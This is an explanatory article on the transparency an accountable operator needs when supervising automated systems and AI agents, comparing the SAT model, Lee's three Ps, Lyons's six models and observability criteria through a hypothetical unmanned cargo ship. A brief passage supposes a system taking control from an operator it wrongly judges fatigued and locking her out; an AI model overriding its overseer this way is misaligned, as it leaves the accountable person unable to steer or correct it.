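# Transparency criteria for delegating tasks to automated systems: what an operator must be able to see to remain accountable

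## Delegation, supervision and accountability

Transparency criteria set out what the person supervising an automated system must be able to learn about it, usually its goals, its current state, the reasons for its actions and the expected results. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, developed them for the operators of drones, aircraft, vehicles and power plants. The same questions now arise for AI agents, AI systems that plan and carry out many steps towards a goal using tools such as a browser or a code editor. Several sets of criteria exist, and none is the agreed standard, but all are meant for an operator who supervises the system while it works and answers for the task.

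In a hypothetical case, a small cargo ship sails along a busy coast at night with nobody on board. Its collision-avoidance system combines radar, cameras and radio broadcasts of other ships' positions and courses, and it chooses manoeuvres without asking for approval. An operator supervises the voyage from a control room ashore. She set the destination and the limits within which the system may act, and she can take over the steering or stop the ship. If the ship hits something, she will have to explain to the shipowner and the maritime authority what happened and why she let it happen. At ten past two, the ship turns twenty degrees to starboard without an order from her.

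### Delegation and supervisory control

Delegation means handing a task to another agent by stating an intent, while keeping the right and duty to oversee how the agent carries it out. It is modeled on how people manage other people. Miller (2014), in *Trust and Delegation*, describes it as giving a subordinate part of one's authority and letting the subordinate make decisions within it. The supervisor has to hand over some authority, because delegation saves her no work if she settles every detail in advance.

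Miller's *Delegation Architectures* lists six requirements for the relationship between a supervisor and an unmanned military vehicle acting as her subordinate. The supervisor keeps overall responsibility for the outcome and the authority to match it. She can instruct loosely or in detail. The subordinate knows the domain well enough to be useful, and the supervisor knows what the subordinate can and cannot do. The two share a language for tasks, goals and constraints. The act of delegation defines the limits of the subordinate's authority. The requirement that the supervisor know what the subordinate cannot do is also a requirement for transparency. If a shore operator does not know that a ship's cameras lose small boats in heavy rain, she will not know to give more detailed instructions when rain is on the way.

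She can state her intent in several forms, which Miller treats as building blocks that can be combined. She can give the system a goal (reach the pilot station by six), a plan (follow this route), a prohibition (stay out of the anchorage) or a required intermediate step (pass east of the buoy). The system must comply with each of these or report that it cannot. She can also give it a policy that ranks her priorities, such as clearance from other vessels first, then punctuality, then fuel. A policy covers situations nobody foresaw, but it only requires the system to do as well as it can by the ranking. The system may therefore make a poor trade-off without reporting a failure, and she will notice only if she can see how it weighed the alternatives.

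No set of instructions is complete. Explicit instructions rely on what Miller calls a "backplane" of shared rules and priorities. A human officer would slow down past a harbour full of moored dinghies without being ordered to, but whether a collision-avoidance system does so depends on what its designers put in. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, see this as the main difference between delegating to humans and delegating to machines. A manager can ask a subordinate whether he understands why something matters, and training and shared working life have usually taught him the answer. None of these channels is reliable with an AI agent, so they argue that the supervisor has to make her wider reasons explicit beforehand, in a form she can later inspect.

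Human-factors research has an older name for the operator's job. The engineer Thomas Sheridan called it supervisory control, in which people supervise an automated system instead of running the process directly. As Baum and colleagues explain, he divided the role into five functions. The supervisor *plans* the task before it starts, *teaches* the machine the plan, *monitors* the automatic action, *intervenes* when necessary, and *learns* from the episode for the next one. On the ship, the supervisor plans and teaches by choosing the route and entering the limits, monitors by watching the screen at night, and intervenes by taking the helm from ashore. She learns by reviewing the log the next morning. For an AI agent, the equivalent of the log is the trace, the record of its steps, tool calls, results and comments.

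Each function needs information, some of it before or after the system acts. Baum and colleagues argue that the more a process is automated, the less a supervisor can monitor it without losing the benefit of automation, so effective supervision shifts towards planning beforehand and learning afterwards. Proposals for displaced transparency, which means informing the operator before or after the system acts rather than during the action, are based on the same observation.

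### Accountability

Accountability is the duty to explain and justify an action or decision to someone entitled to judge it and impose consequences. Loi and Spielkamp (2021), in *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations*, divide it into responsibility for actions and choices, answerability, and exposure to sanctions. Answerability means that one party is able and willing to reveal the reasons behind a decision and another has a right to ask for them. Writers agree less on the role of sanctions, which Loi and Spielkamp define broadly enough to include moral blame or the loss of a customer.

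Being accountable for an outcome is different from causing it. The steering gear caused the ship's turn, and perhaps a programming error two years earlier did too, but a steering gear cannot be held accountable. The operator is accountable for the turn despite having touched nothing. Accountability also differs from legal liability, which concerns who must pay or may face punishment under the law. An insurer can settle a claim in full when nobody has explained the turn, and an employee can owe her manager an explanation for something no court would examine.

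Blame is harder to separate from accountability, because people often ask for an account in order to decide whom to blame. To blame someone is to judge that she acted badly. An operator who gives a full account and shows that she took every sensible precaution is not to blame, but she is still accountable. Baum and colleagues defend a strong version of this view, called strict moral answerability, which holds that the person who delegates owes an explanation whether or not she was at fault, because she had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. One can reject this philosophical position about what people owe one another and still accept that explaining an action is different from being at fault for it.

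Conversely, someone can be blamed without any accountability resulting. Loi and Spielkamp describe a human-resources employee who ranks job applicants with rating software. She was poorly trained, has little time, and is under pressure from her managers to use the tool, which is unsuited to the post. When asked for her reasons, she truthfully answers that the rating looked like the best available guide. No reasonable applicant would find that satisfactory, and punishing her would not supply the missing reasons. The managers are partly responsible, but an applicant who can question only the employee cannot hold them to account. The shore operator would be in a similar position if the shipowner had given her eight ships to watch and half a day's instruction in the software.

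### Transparency and its neighbours

Researchers use "transparency" in two nearly opposite senses. In the first, a machine is transparent when its user sees *through* it and hardly notices it. Someone who handles objects with a remote robot arm, for example, wants short delays and an immersive display so that she can work as if no machine stood in between. In the second, the user notices the machine and sees *into* it, learning what it is doing, why, and what it will do next. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) describes both senses and adopts the second for its review of experiments. The second is also the sense that matters for delegation. With a flawless video picture from the ship's bridge, which is transparent in the first sense, the operator could see the lights of a ferry and still not know whether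 the system had detected it.

Transparency is the degree to which a system lets its operator understand its goals, state, reasoning and expected results. The literature uses the related terms interpretability and explainability loosely. Van de Merwe and colleagues, for example, mention both alongside transparency as things whose absence leaves an operator unable to grasp what an agent is doing. In a common usage, a model is interpretable if a person can follow how its inputs lead to its outputs. Explainability is the capacity to give understandable reasons for a particular output, often through a separate method that runs afterwards. Transparency is broader than either because it also covers information such as a ship's remaining fuel, current destination and planned course for the next ten minutes, all of which the operator needs even though they are neither the workings of a model nor reasons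 for an output.

Transparency also depends on the person and the situation. Loi and Spielkamp note that explainability depends on the user's cognitive abilities. Time matters as much as ability. An engineer at a desk may be able to read the system's decision rules line by line, but the operator with a ferry approaching has no time to use them. She needs accessible information, meaning information she can obtain, understand and use in the time available.

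Accessible information can still be wrong. Miller wrote in 2014 that machines had, at least until then, never tried to mislead a supervisor into thinking that they were following instructions. Even without such an attempt, a system's stated reason can be inaccurate if the part that writes the explanation is not the part that chose the action. Researchers use the term "faithfulness" for the degree to which a stated reason reflects what actually produced the output.

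### Situation awareness and trust

Supervisors need situation awareness, which the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley described in three levels: perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means, and anticipating what comes next. For example, the shore operator perceives that a ferry is four nautical miles off on the starboard bow and that her own ship has turned twenty degrees to starboard. She understands that her ship is giving way, as the rules for crossing vessels require. She anticipates that it will pass behind the ferry in about ten minutes and then return to its route. An operator can succeed at one level and fail at the next, such as by reading every number correctly but mistaking the turn for a steering fault. The SAT model (Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency), one of the main sets of transparency criteria, uses the same three levels to sort what an agent should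 show.

Critics have objected that the concept can be circular, because investigators conclude from a wrong response that the operator had lost awareness, and then explain the wrong response by that loss. This is a fair criticism of many accident reports, but it has less force against experiments that measure awareness separately, for instance by pausing a simulation and asking the operator what the ship is about to do.

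Even an operator with good awareness cannot verify everything, so she must rely partly on trust. In an influential review of trust in automation, Lee and See hold that trust guides people's reliance on a machine when its complexity or an unforeseen situation makes a complete understanding impractical. They define trust as an attitude, the expectation under uncertainty that the agent will help a person reach their goals. Trust is calibrated when it matches the system's reliability in the case at hand. For example, a collision-avoidance system may be excellent with large ships in open water and poor with wooden boats close to shore. An operator who trusts it moderately everywhere will trust it too little in the first case and too much in the second.

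Badly calibrated trust leads to two errors. Misuse is accepting the system's output when it is wrong, as when the operator allows a turn that points the ship at an unlit kayak. Disuse is rejecting the output when it is right, as when she cancels a correct turn and brings the ship closer to the ferry. (Some writers use the terms more broadly, for relying on automation too much or too little.) A display that only makes operators more trusting will reduce disuse but increase misuse, so a rise in trust is not by itself evidence that the display has helped.

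### The monitoring left to people

All of this assumes that somebody is paying attention. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why that is a lot to assume. Writing mainly about process plants such as chemical works, she observed that designers who think human operators are unreliable automate whatever they can, and leave operators the tasks they could not work out how to automate. In practice, operators have to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

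People are bad at monitoring automated systems. Vigilance studies have found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An automatic alarm can do the monitoring instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm breaks down. Making operators keep a written log does not solve the problem either, since people can write down numbers without taking them in.

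Taking over is no easier. Manual skills fade without use, and a failure is likely to require more skill than usual. The operator also lacks a feel for the current state of the process, which takes time to build. Bainbridge mentions manual operators who came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to acquire it. A shore operator whose alarm sounds when the ferry is ten minutes away has less time than that.

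Bainbridge calls checking a computer's decisions "an impossible task" when the computer decides faster than a person and takes more into account. Nobody can verify in real time that it is following its rules correctly, so the operator can only judge at a more general level whether its decisions look acceptable. If the owners installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough for the job, it is unclear what standard the operator should use.

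The paper is short and reports no new experiment, and the half-hour limit applies to displays on which almost nothing happens, unlike those on a ship in a crowded strait. Later researchers have nevertheless kept the core of the argument. Van de Merwe and colleagues describe an "automation conundrum" in which the more reliable automation becomes, the less likely its supervisor is to notice critical information and intervene effectively. On the ship, months of faultless collision avoidance would leave the supervisor poorly prepared to step in when the system makes a mistake.

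Later writers would recognise several of Bainbridge's remedies as transparency criteria. Displays should show target values next to actual ones. Automatic systems should fail obviously, because a controller that quietly compensates for a growing fault hides the fault until it is beyond control. If a person must monitor the details of a computer's decisions, the computer has to make them by methods and at a speed the person can follow, even where this is technically less efficient. Otherwise an operator who disagrees with a decision cannot trace it back to the step she disputes. On the ship, the system might make fewer and earlier course changes than the most economical track would require, so that the operator has time to understand each one before the next begins.

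## Why an accountable person must be able to see what the machine is doing

An operator who cannot see what a machine is doing will supervise it badly, which is a practical reason to inform her. There is also a moral reason, which concerns fairness to the operator. If a shipowner makes the shore operator answer for the voyage, he should not leave her guessing why the ship turned. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

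1. It is fair to hold someone to account for a delegated task only if she could have noticed a failure and acted on it.
2. She could have noticed a failure only if she knew enough about the machine's aims, its state and the grounds for its actions.
3. She has that knowledge only if the system, or the organisation that runs it, supplies it.
4. So whoever makes her accountable owes her the information.

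Support for these premises comes mainly from research on human oversight of AI and from philosophical work on meaningful human control, an idea that began in the debate about autonomous weapons. Each premise is plausible in ordinary cases but harder to defend in unusual ones.

### Being able to notice and act

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets out four conditions that a person must meet to reduce the risks of an AI system she oversees. Causal power means she can make a real difference to the system or its effects. Epistemic access means she knows enough about her situation to recognise a risk and the action that would avert it. Self-control means she can decide on an action and carry it through, which she may be unable to do if she is exhausted or so bored that her mind wanders. Fitting intentions means she wants to reduce the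 risk. A racist who oversees admissions software and overrides it whenever it ranks people of colour highly may meet every condition except this one.

Following a common view in philosophy, Sterz and colleagues hold that a person is morally responsible for something if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access and self-control with respect to it. They treat effective oversight as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. On this view, an operator without the relevant knowledge is a poor safeguard and is not morally responsible for the failure she missed. Since responsibility is one element of accountability, this supports the first premise. However, Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much knowledge or power is "sufficient", because a factory robot and an admissions tool require different amounts.

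Suppose the shore operator sees on her screen that the ship's turn will take it into a kayak. She presses the override at once, but the satellite link is down and the ship holds its turn. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) examined several high-profile accidents with automated systems and their media coverage, and introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for a person in roughly this position, who gets the blame for an outcome although she had limited control over the machine that produced it. EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers in industry, explains that while a car's crumple zone protects the driver, a moral crumple zone protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator. A newspaper column on the blog Memex applies the term to the operators at Three Mile Island, the Air France pilots and the safety driver in the Uber car.

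The kayak case fits the first premise, since blaming this operator would be unfair. But it also shows that information alone does not make accountability fair, and can even harm the operator. The ship's log records that the warning reached her screen three minutes before the collision, so a hasty investigator will conclude that she knew and failed to act. Control can also be illusory in less dramatic ways. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for interventions that only seem to make a difference, such as a stop button that does not work or an override that nobody in the workplace takes into account. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn of oversight structures that give people the responsibility for preventing harm but not the agency to do it.

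Overseers may feel their lack of control. In an experiment involving a drone crash, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash, than participants who had one. This is evidence about what people feel, not what they deserve, but it suggests that designers cannot treat knowledge and control as separate items.

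The chance to notice and act can come before the failure. A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time, but he is responsible for the crash because he chose to drink when he knew he would be driving. Philosophers call this tracing, and *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) extends it from one person's earlier choices to a chain of people and machines. If the first premise also covers earlier opportunities, it is compatible with the strict answerability that Baum and colleagues defend, which rests on such an opportunity.

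Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also mention someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin. He must answer for the result because he knows he is relying on chance, even though he cannot know how the coin will land. Likewise, a person who freely chooses a machine she knows to be unpredictable answers for that choice. The shore operator made no such choice if the shipowner installed the system and then assigned her to watch it.

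Strict liability is consistent with the first premise because it settles only who bears the cost of a harm, not who is accountable for it. Under it, the law makes people pay for harm they could neither foresee nor prevent. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note that tort and strict liability require only a fairly simple causal control over events, whereas criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. A legislature might well make the shipowner pay for every collision because he profits from the voyage, can insure it and chose the system. Making the operator strictly liable, however, would create a moral crumple zone by statute. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that holding people legally responsible when they lacked the relevant control may be hard to enforce in court as well as unfair.

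### Knowing the machine's aims, state and grounds

Suppose that the override and the satellite link both work, but the screen shows only the ship's position and a green light. The operator could have stopped the ship but did not, because she had no sign that anything was wrong. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven deny that being present and able to press a button is enough to put a person in such a post in control. Ignorance is not always an excuse, however. If the screen had shown the kayak while she was reading a novel, she could have seen it and would have to explain why she missed it.

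To recognise a failure, an operator must know the machine's aim as well as its state. A turn of twenty degrees is an error if the ship should be holding its course but correct if it should be giving way to a ferry. Some aims are closer to the action than others. Baum and colleagues, drawing on work by Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, distinguish proximal reasons, such as the intention to brake now or to send this draft, from more distant ones, and point out that a system can follow the proximal reasons perfectly while failing the distant ones. A ship might keep exactly one mile from every other vessel, as instructed, by cutting through a fishing ground that its owner has promised to avoid. An operator who could see only the one-mile target would count this as a success.

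The grounds matter because a system can be right for the wrong reason. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven make this point through a condition they call tracking, which requires a system to respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances and to the facts that bear on them. They adapt it from the philosopher Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. For Nozick, a person knows something only if it is true, she believes it, she would not believe it if it were false, and she would still believe it if it were true in slightly different circumstances. Applied to the ship, let *P* stand for "there is a small boat ahead". The collision-avoidance system tracks *P* if two things hold over a wide range of weather, light and traffic:

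- if *P* were true, the system would report a boat;
- if *P* were false, the system would not report one.

Both statements concern what would happen in other circumstances, so a correct report tonight establishes neither. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's example is a classifier that learned to distinguish photographs of wolves and huskies. It gave good results by detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures and absent from the husky pictures. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. A supervisor who saw only the labels would have found nothing wrong until such a picture appeared, but one who knew the classifier relied on snow could have predicted the mistake.

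A serious objection to the second premise is that people successfully supervise others whose reasoning they cannot see. A harbour master may have no idea how an experienced pilot judges a current, but she still employs him and answers for the harbour. Wood (2026) argues in *AI, Trust, and Teaming* that trust does not require transparency and arguably never has, since human minds are opaque and we trust one another anyway. Dogs are opaque too, and armies rely on them. He proposes that people who work with opaque AI systems, above all in war, should think of themselves as handlers rather than users. A handler is responsible for what the dog does, because judging when to let it off the leash is central to the job. She can make that judgment because she knows the animal well enough to sense when it is likely to misbehave. Wood observes that pet owners often trust their animals more than an animal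 psychologist would, despite knowing far less about why the animals behave as they do.

A harbour master can ask a human pilot for his reasons, and the pilot is accountable too. If the pilot runs a ship aground, he will have to explain it to his own profession. When people delegate a task to a machine, they must also answer for whatever a human subordinate would have answered for.

Wood's proposal for handlers is harder to dismiss, because he expects them to know the system well. He wants them present during its training. They should know what data it learns from and what mistakes it makes, and they should try to trick or break it. After a deployment, they should help find and repair faults. Without all this, he says, a handler will not know when the system is liable to err. He also accepts that handlers cannot be sure how a system will behave in a new environment. So under his proposal,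 an accountable person needs thorough knowledge of how the system learned and where it fails, rather than an explanation of each action, and she needs most of that knowledge before the task begins.

This is a reason to weaken the second premise. The "grounds" a supervisor must know need not be the mechanism behind each output. Sterz and colleagues also say an overseer can be unsure or even ignorant about parts of her situation if she knows enough to achieve her purpose. If the shore operator has spent a year watching the system in rain and knows that it loses track of small boats, she may supervise it better than someone with a detailed display and no experience.

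A good track record is still weaker evidence for a machine than for a dog. The wolf classifier would have had an excellent record until it was first shown a husky in snow. Wood notes that dogs make mistakes out of fear or frenzy, which a handler can learn to read, whereas an AI system may fail because of a programming error, a bad data set or enemy interference. He adds that a dog's mistake tends to be confined to one situation, while an AI system's mistake may point to a larger fault, which a network can spread across many platforms at once. A software update can also change a ship's behaviour overnight, so that some of what the operator has learned about it no longer applies.

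Wood's argument is conceptual, and he says that only empirical research can show whether explanations help handlers or dull their instincts. His proposal also depends on access to the system's training, which many operators will never have. He says that one cannot simply buy a trained dog and expect it to listen, but most shipowners would buy a finished system. An operator who was absent from the training needs more information while the system runs.

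### Where the knowledge comes from

The third premise is too strong, because an operator can find out some things for herself. A radar station ashore, for example, might show her the kayak. But she can learn whether the ship's own system had detected the kayak, and what the system was about to do, only from the system or from the people who built, tested and bought it.

An accountable person also has some duty to seek out the information she needs. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss aircraft with collision-avoidance systems, to which pilots defer by default in split-second emergencies, though they can override them. Van den Hoven argues that a pilot must check before the flight whether the equipment will let him do what he ought to do, or have someone check it for him. If he could have checked but did not, and the system then prevents him from avoiding a collision, he is responsible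 because of that earlier omission. But he relies on engineers, mechanics and inspectors for most of what he knows about the aircraft, and if they failed in their part, they may be responsible instead. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven infer that designers are obliged not to make the user's check impossible or unduly difficult. This is close to the conclusion of the argument here, but it places the duty on the designer rather than the employer.

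The rest of their theory supports the operator less than one might expect. Their formal tracing condition requires that at least one person involved in the system's design or use is in a position to understand what the system can do and that others may rightly hold her responsible for its effects. That person could be a designer, so a ship might be under meaningful human control even if the woman watching it understood very little, provided she was not the one who had to answer for it. The condition supports the argument only if it applies to the particular person whom the organisation holds accountable.

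Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven insist that the same person must have both the technical understanding and the sense of responsibility. They describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that the commanders will deal with them, and commanders who accept responsibility for using the weapon but overestimate it because they lack training. The people with the necessary knowledge do not feel responsible, which creates a responsibility gap.

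Public administration offers more ordinary examples. Loi and Spielkamp describe an ideal case in which a person delegates tasks to software, the software contributes to her goals exactly as she intends, and she is fully aware of how relying on it affects her own beliefs. In that case she keeps full responsibility. They think this is rare, and they call the usual departures from it imperfect delegation. Responsibility may be spread across an organisation so that nobody can easily say whose decision it was. Someone else may have given the software goals that conflict with the user's, while she has little choice but to use it. Or the user may accept the software without understanding what it does. The human-resources employee with the unsuitable rating software has at least two of these problems.

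Loi and Spielkamp say that answerability exists formally but not substantially when the public can question only such an employee, and not her managers or the software company. They also imagine a supplier whose chief executive builds sounder principles into the software than the administration asked for, without the administration knowing. The public benefits, but no official can tell citizens which principles the state is applying to them. The good results do not make up for this if answerability to the governed is part of democratic self-government, and not only a means to good decisions.

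### What the organisation owes

The premises establish only that it is unfair to hold the operator to account without the information, not that she must receive it. The shipowner could also avoid the unfairness by taking on the accountability himself, or by not running the ship unmanned. Whoever makes a person accountable must therefore either give her the information or stop holding her to account for failures she could not have detected. For her accountability to be fair, she also needs a working override and enough time to use it.

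Holding operators accountable without giving them information can also make supervision worse. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people who expect to explain themselves may pay closer attention. But they add that an overseer who has to file a report after every override may let a doubtful output stand if she thinks she could not justify rejecting it. An operator who cannot see the reasons for the system's output will often be in that position, because she can report only her own unease.

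The legal scholar Ben Green would object to the whole approach. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty of them restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, fourteen emphasise human discretion, and seven require human input to be "meaningful". Green argues that research gives little reason to think people can do what these policies expect. In one study he cites, London police using live facial recognition judged the computer's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Giving people more information does not reliably help. He cites experiments in which explanations increased people's trust in an algorithm's recommendations even when these were wrong, and one in which transparency made people worse at detecting a model's errors.

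Green also argues that oversight policies legitimise bad systems and shift the blame onto the people who use them. After the Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial-recognition match, the police chief and representatives of the three companies behind the system blamed the people who had used it. The chief said the investigation had failed, not the technology, yet he admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green accepts that the officers could have investigated more thoroughly, but he holds the chief and the vendors, who had chosen to deploy the system, more responsible. This is a moral crumple zone in which the operators were partly at fault, and it is probably more typical than the case of the blameless woman with the broken satellite link.

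Giving an operator information can also be a way to shift blame onto her. In *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a tool that scores the risk that a defendant will be arrested again, as long as the score came with a list of known concerns and the judge kept discretion over the sentence. Green thinks these conditions eased the court's doubts without fixing the problems that caused them. He argues that if the court did not trust the scores, it should have barred them until they improved. A shipowner could likewise install a detailed display, have the operator sign for it, and treat every later collision as her failure to read the screen.

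Sterz and colleagues reply that such critics should not dismiss oversight before settling what would make it effective, and they describe the overall evidence as mixed. Green himself cites an evaluation in which child-welfare staff in Pennsylvania overrode many of an algorithm's errors. He also defines oversight narrowly, as a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm makes a particular prediction, as when a judge reads a risk score, and most of his evidence concerns tasks like this. The results may not apply to someone who supervises a ship for hours and can check the machine against the physical world.

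His evidence does show that a real operator may miss a failure that an ideal operator would notice from the same information. Under his proposal, which he calls institutional oversight, an agency would have to justify using an algorithm in writing before adopting it, and show by experiment, first with laypeople and then with practitioners, that people can oversee it as intended. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. Even this process would not justify a system whose purpose is unjust, since a well-informed overseer would only help it run more smoothly. For the cargo ship, whose purpose nobody disputes, the equivalent would be a trial before the first unmanned voyage. Operators would face realistic failures using the actual display and override, and the owner would count how many they catch in time.

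## The main sets of criteria: goals, state, reasoning and expected outcomes

The proposed sets of criteria mostly agree that a display should show the machine's goals, state, reasoning and expected results. They disagree about what else it should show, such as the weather, the division of work between person and machine, or the operator's tiredness.

### The SAT model

Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, proposed the SAT model at the US Army Research Laboratory. They treat transparency as a quality of the interface, and divide the information an operator needs into three levels:

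- Level 1 is the agent's current state, goals, intentions and proposed actions.
- Level 2 is the reasoning behind those actions, including the constraints and affordances the agent considers when planning. An affordance is a feature of the situation that helps the agent, such as a clear line of sight.
- Level 3 is the agent's projection of the future: the predicted consequences, the likelihood of success or failure, and the uncertainty of these predictions.

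The levels follow Endsley's three levels of situation awareness. In Endsley's account each level builds on the one before, but Chen and colleagues say that their levels "are simply different aspects" of transparency and that an operator may not need all three. If time is short, she may need only the proposed action (level 1) and the projected outcome (level 3) to make a sufficiently informed decision.

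With a ferry two minutes away, the shore operator could decide whether to let a turn stand after reading only "turning to starboard" and "passing half a mile behind". To explain to the shipowner the next morning why the ship turned, she would also need level 2, the system's reasoning. Chen and colleagues were considering the decision to intervene, so their shortcut of skipping level 2 does not apply when the operator must explain the turn afterwards.

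Chen and colleagues also collect designs for each level, mostly for people who supervise military vehicles. At level 1, a planned route appears on the map as a dashed line, which turns solid when the operator confirms it. At level 2, the size of a vehicle's icon shows how soon it could reach a target and the opacity shows how well equipped it is for the job, so the operator can see why the agent did not choose the nearest vehicle. At level 3, a band around the projected path widens where the agent is less certain. They recommend ranges or confidence limits over bare probabilities, which people misread. For example, a rise from 0.95 to 0.99 looks small, but expressed as odds it is about fivefold, from 19:1 to 99:1.

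Four years later the laboratory's researchers concluded that the original model might not be sufficient for complex military environments. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2018) extended it in two ways. Under teamwork transparency, the agent also shows which tasks are its own, which are the human's and which need both. Under bidirectional transparency, the human shares her goals, reasoning and expectations with the agent, and can correct its plan, reasons or forecast. Suppose the ship's system is steering around a naval exercise area, and the operator knows the exercise ended at midnight. She can tell the system to drop the area if it is listed among the constraints, but if she sees only the route, she may never notice that the detour is pointless.

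The extended model, Dynamic SAT, also describes how the levels affect one another inside the agent. In one example from the paper, an autonomous vehicle driving towards a sign gets stuck in a mud puddle. Its state no longer matches its forecast, so it replans and adopts a new goal of getting out of the mud. A supervisor who knew only the original goal would now be wrong about the vehicle's current one. The extension suits only agents that can learn from human input or at least understand it, which rules out much existing automation.

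### Purpose, process and performance

The SAT model draws on earlier research by Lee and See, who identified three factors behind people's trust in automation, known as the three Ps. As Chen and colleagues explain them, purpose concerns whether people are using the automation as its designer intended, process concerns whether its algorithm is appropriate for the task, and performance concerns its reliability, predictability and capability. In 2012, Lee proposed that a system should show its operator all three, along with their history, in a simplified form such as an integrated graphical display.

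The purpose criterion helps an operator notice when a system is being used in conditions it was not built for, which the operator can miss using the SAT levels alone. For example, a collision-avoidance system built for open water may display its goals, reasons and forecasts clearly while its owner uses it in a crowded harbour, where it should not be running. However, the three Ps do not include a forecast of the current manoeuvre's outcome.

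### Lyons's models

Lyons (2013), in *Being Transparent about Transparency*, objected that earlier research had mostly restricted transparency to explanations of a robot's behaviour. He proposed six "models", each a body of knowledge that the robot, or the wider system around it, should convey to its user:

- The intentional model covers why the robot exists and how it behaves in general, including any moral rules its designers gave it.
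- The task model covers the task at hand, the robot's current goal, its progress, its capabilities in this context and its errors.
- The analytical model covers the principles by which it analyses data and makes decisions.
- The environment model covers its understanding of the terrain, the weather, possible hostility and the time available.
- The teamwork model covers which tasks belong to the robot and which to the human, and the robot's current level of autonomy.
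- The human state model covers the robot's estimate of the user's cognitive, emotional and physical condition.

Lyons illustrates the task model with a search-and-rescue robot that hovers over one spot for a long time. The hovering makes sense if the operator knows the robot is checking a victim for signs of life, but she will suspect a fault if she believes it is returning to base. To interpret the behaviour correctly, she needs to know the robot's current goal.

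Lyons does not expect a screen to show all of this. Training can convey much of the intentional and analytical models before the work begins. This agrees with Wood's view that handlers should know their systems well before deploying them. Lyons also says users should know in advance whether a robot may override a human order, and why and when it might do so.

The human state model is the most troubling for an accountable operator. Lyons suggests that a robot that senses a person's fatigue might alert her, or even take control if her condition could be dangerous. If the ship's system wrongly classified the shore operator as asleep and locked her out, she would be accountable for a ship she could not steer. She would need to see what the system had inferred about her and have a quick way to correct it.

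### Observability, predictability and directability

Another tradition starts from teamwork. *How to make automated systems team players* names two characteristics that designers must build in from the beginning. Observability means that users can see what the automated agents are doing and will do next, and directability means that users can change what the agents do. In *Coactive Design*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) add predictability, meaning that the machine behaves regularly enough for others to plan around it. They want robots to be interdependent teammates instead of remote-controlled tools or independent automatons, and they treat all three properties as requirements for this.

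A system is predictable if its operator can anticipate its actions without a displayed forecast. A ship that always gives way early, with one clear turn to starboard, is predictable even if its display fails. A ship that accurately announces each manoeuvre a minute ahead is still unpredictable if every announcement surprises its operator.

Directability is a form of control, and writers disagree about whether it is part of transparency. *System Transparency in Shared Autonomy*, a review, treats transparency as the observability and predictability of a system's behaviour. Chen and colleagues cite work that counts directability as part of transparency, along with "broadening", which lets operators compare solutions by asking what would happen if they chose differently. Under either definition, an operator should be able to see whether her controls are working before she needs them. Otherwise,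 she will discover a fault such as a broken satellite link only when she presses the override.

| Set of criteria | What it requires | What it omits |
|---|---|---|
| Lee's purpose, process and performance | Whether the use suits the design; whether the algorithm suits the task; reliability and capability; the history of all three | The expected result of the present action; the division of work |
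| SAT as Chen and colleagues first proposed it | State, goals and proposed actions; reasoning and constraints; predicted results and uncertainty | Whether the machine suits the task; the division of work; a way to change the plan |
| SAT as Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues extended it | The same information from both human and agent; roles in shared tasks; a way for the human to correct the agent | Whether the machine suits the task; who else can give it instructions |
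| The six models of Lyons | Purpose and general conduct; task and progress; principles of analysis; environment; division of work; the user's condition | A forecast of the result with its uncertainty |
| Observability, predictability and directability | Visible activity and intentions; regular behaviour; a way to redirect the machine | A fixed list of contents; reasons as a separate item; uncertainty |

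### The display for one crossing encounter

At ten past two, the ship is heading due north at 12 knots in heavy rain. A ferry is four nautical miles off on the starboard bow, heading west at 16 knots. If both hold their course and speed, they will pass about 0.4 miles apart, which is less than the operator's minimum of 0.5. The ship turns twenty degrees to starboard and will pass about 0.9 miles behind the ferry ten minutes later. A display that followed each criterion might show the operator the lines below. The encounter and the reliability figures are invented.

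| Criterion | What the operator would see |
|---|---|
| SAT level 1 | Heading 020°, 12 knots. Goal: pass behind the ferry, then resume the route to the pilot station. Next turn at 02:22. |
| SAT level 2 | Ferry crossing from starboard, so this ship gives way. Present course too close (0.4 miles, minimum 0.5). A larger turn would lead into shallow water. Slowing down would take too long. |
| SAT level 3 | Closest distance 0.9 miles at 02:20, likely range 0.7 to 1.1, if the ferry holds its course and speed. Arrival two minutes late. |
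| Lee: purpose | Designed for coastal traffic. Not designed for harbours. Current use: coastal. |
| Lee: process | Combines radar, cameras and position broadcasts. Assumes that other vessels keep a steady course. |
| Lee: performance | In trials, found 998 of 1,000 large ships, but only 61 of 100 small boats in heavy rain. |
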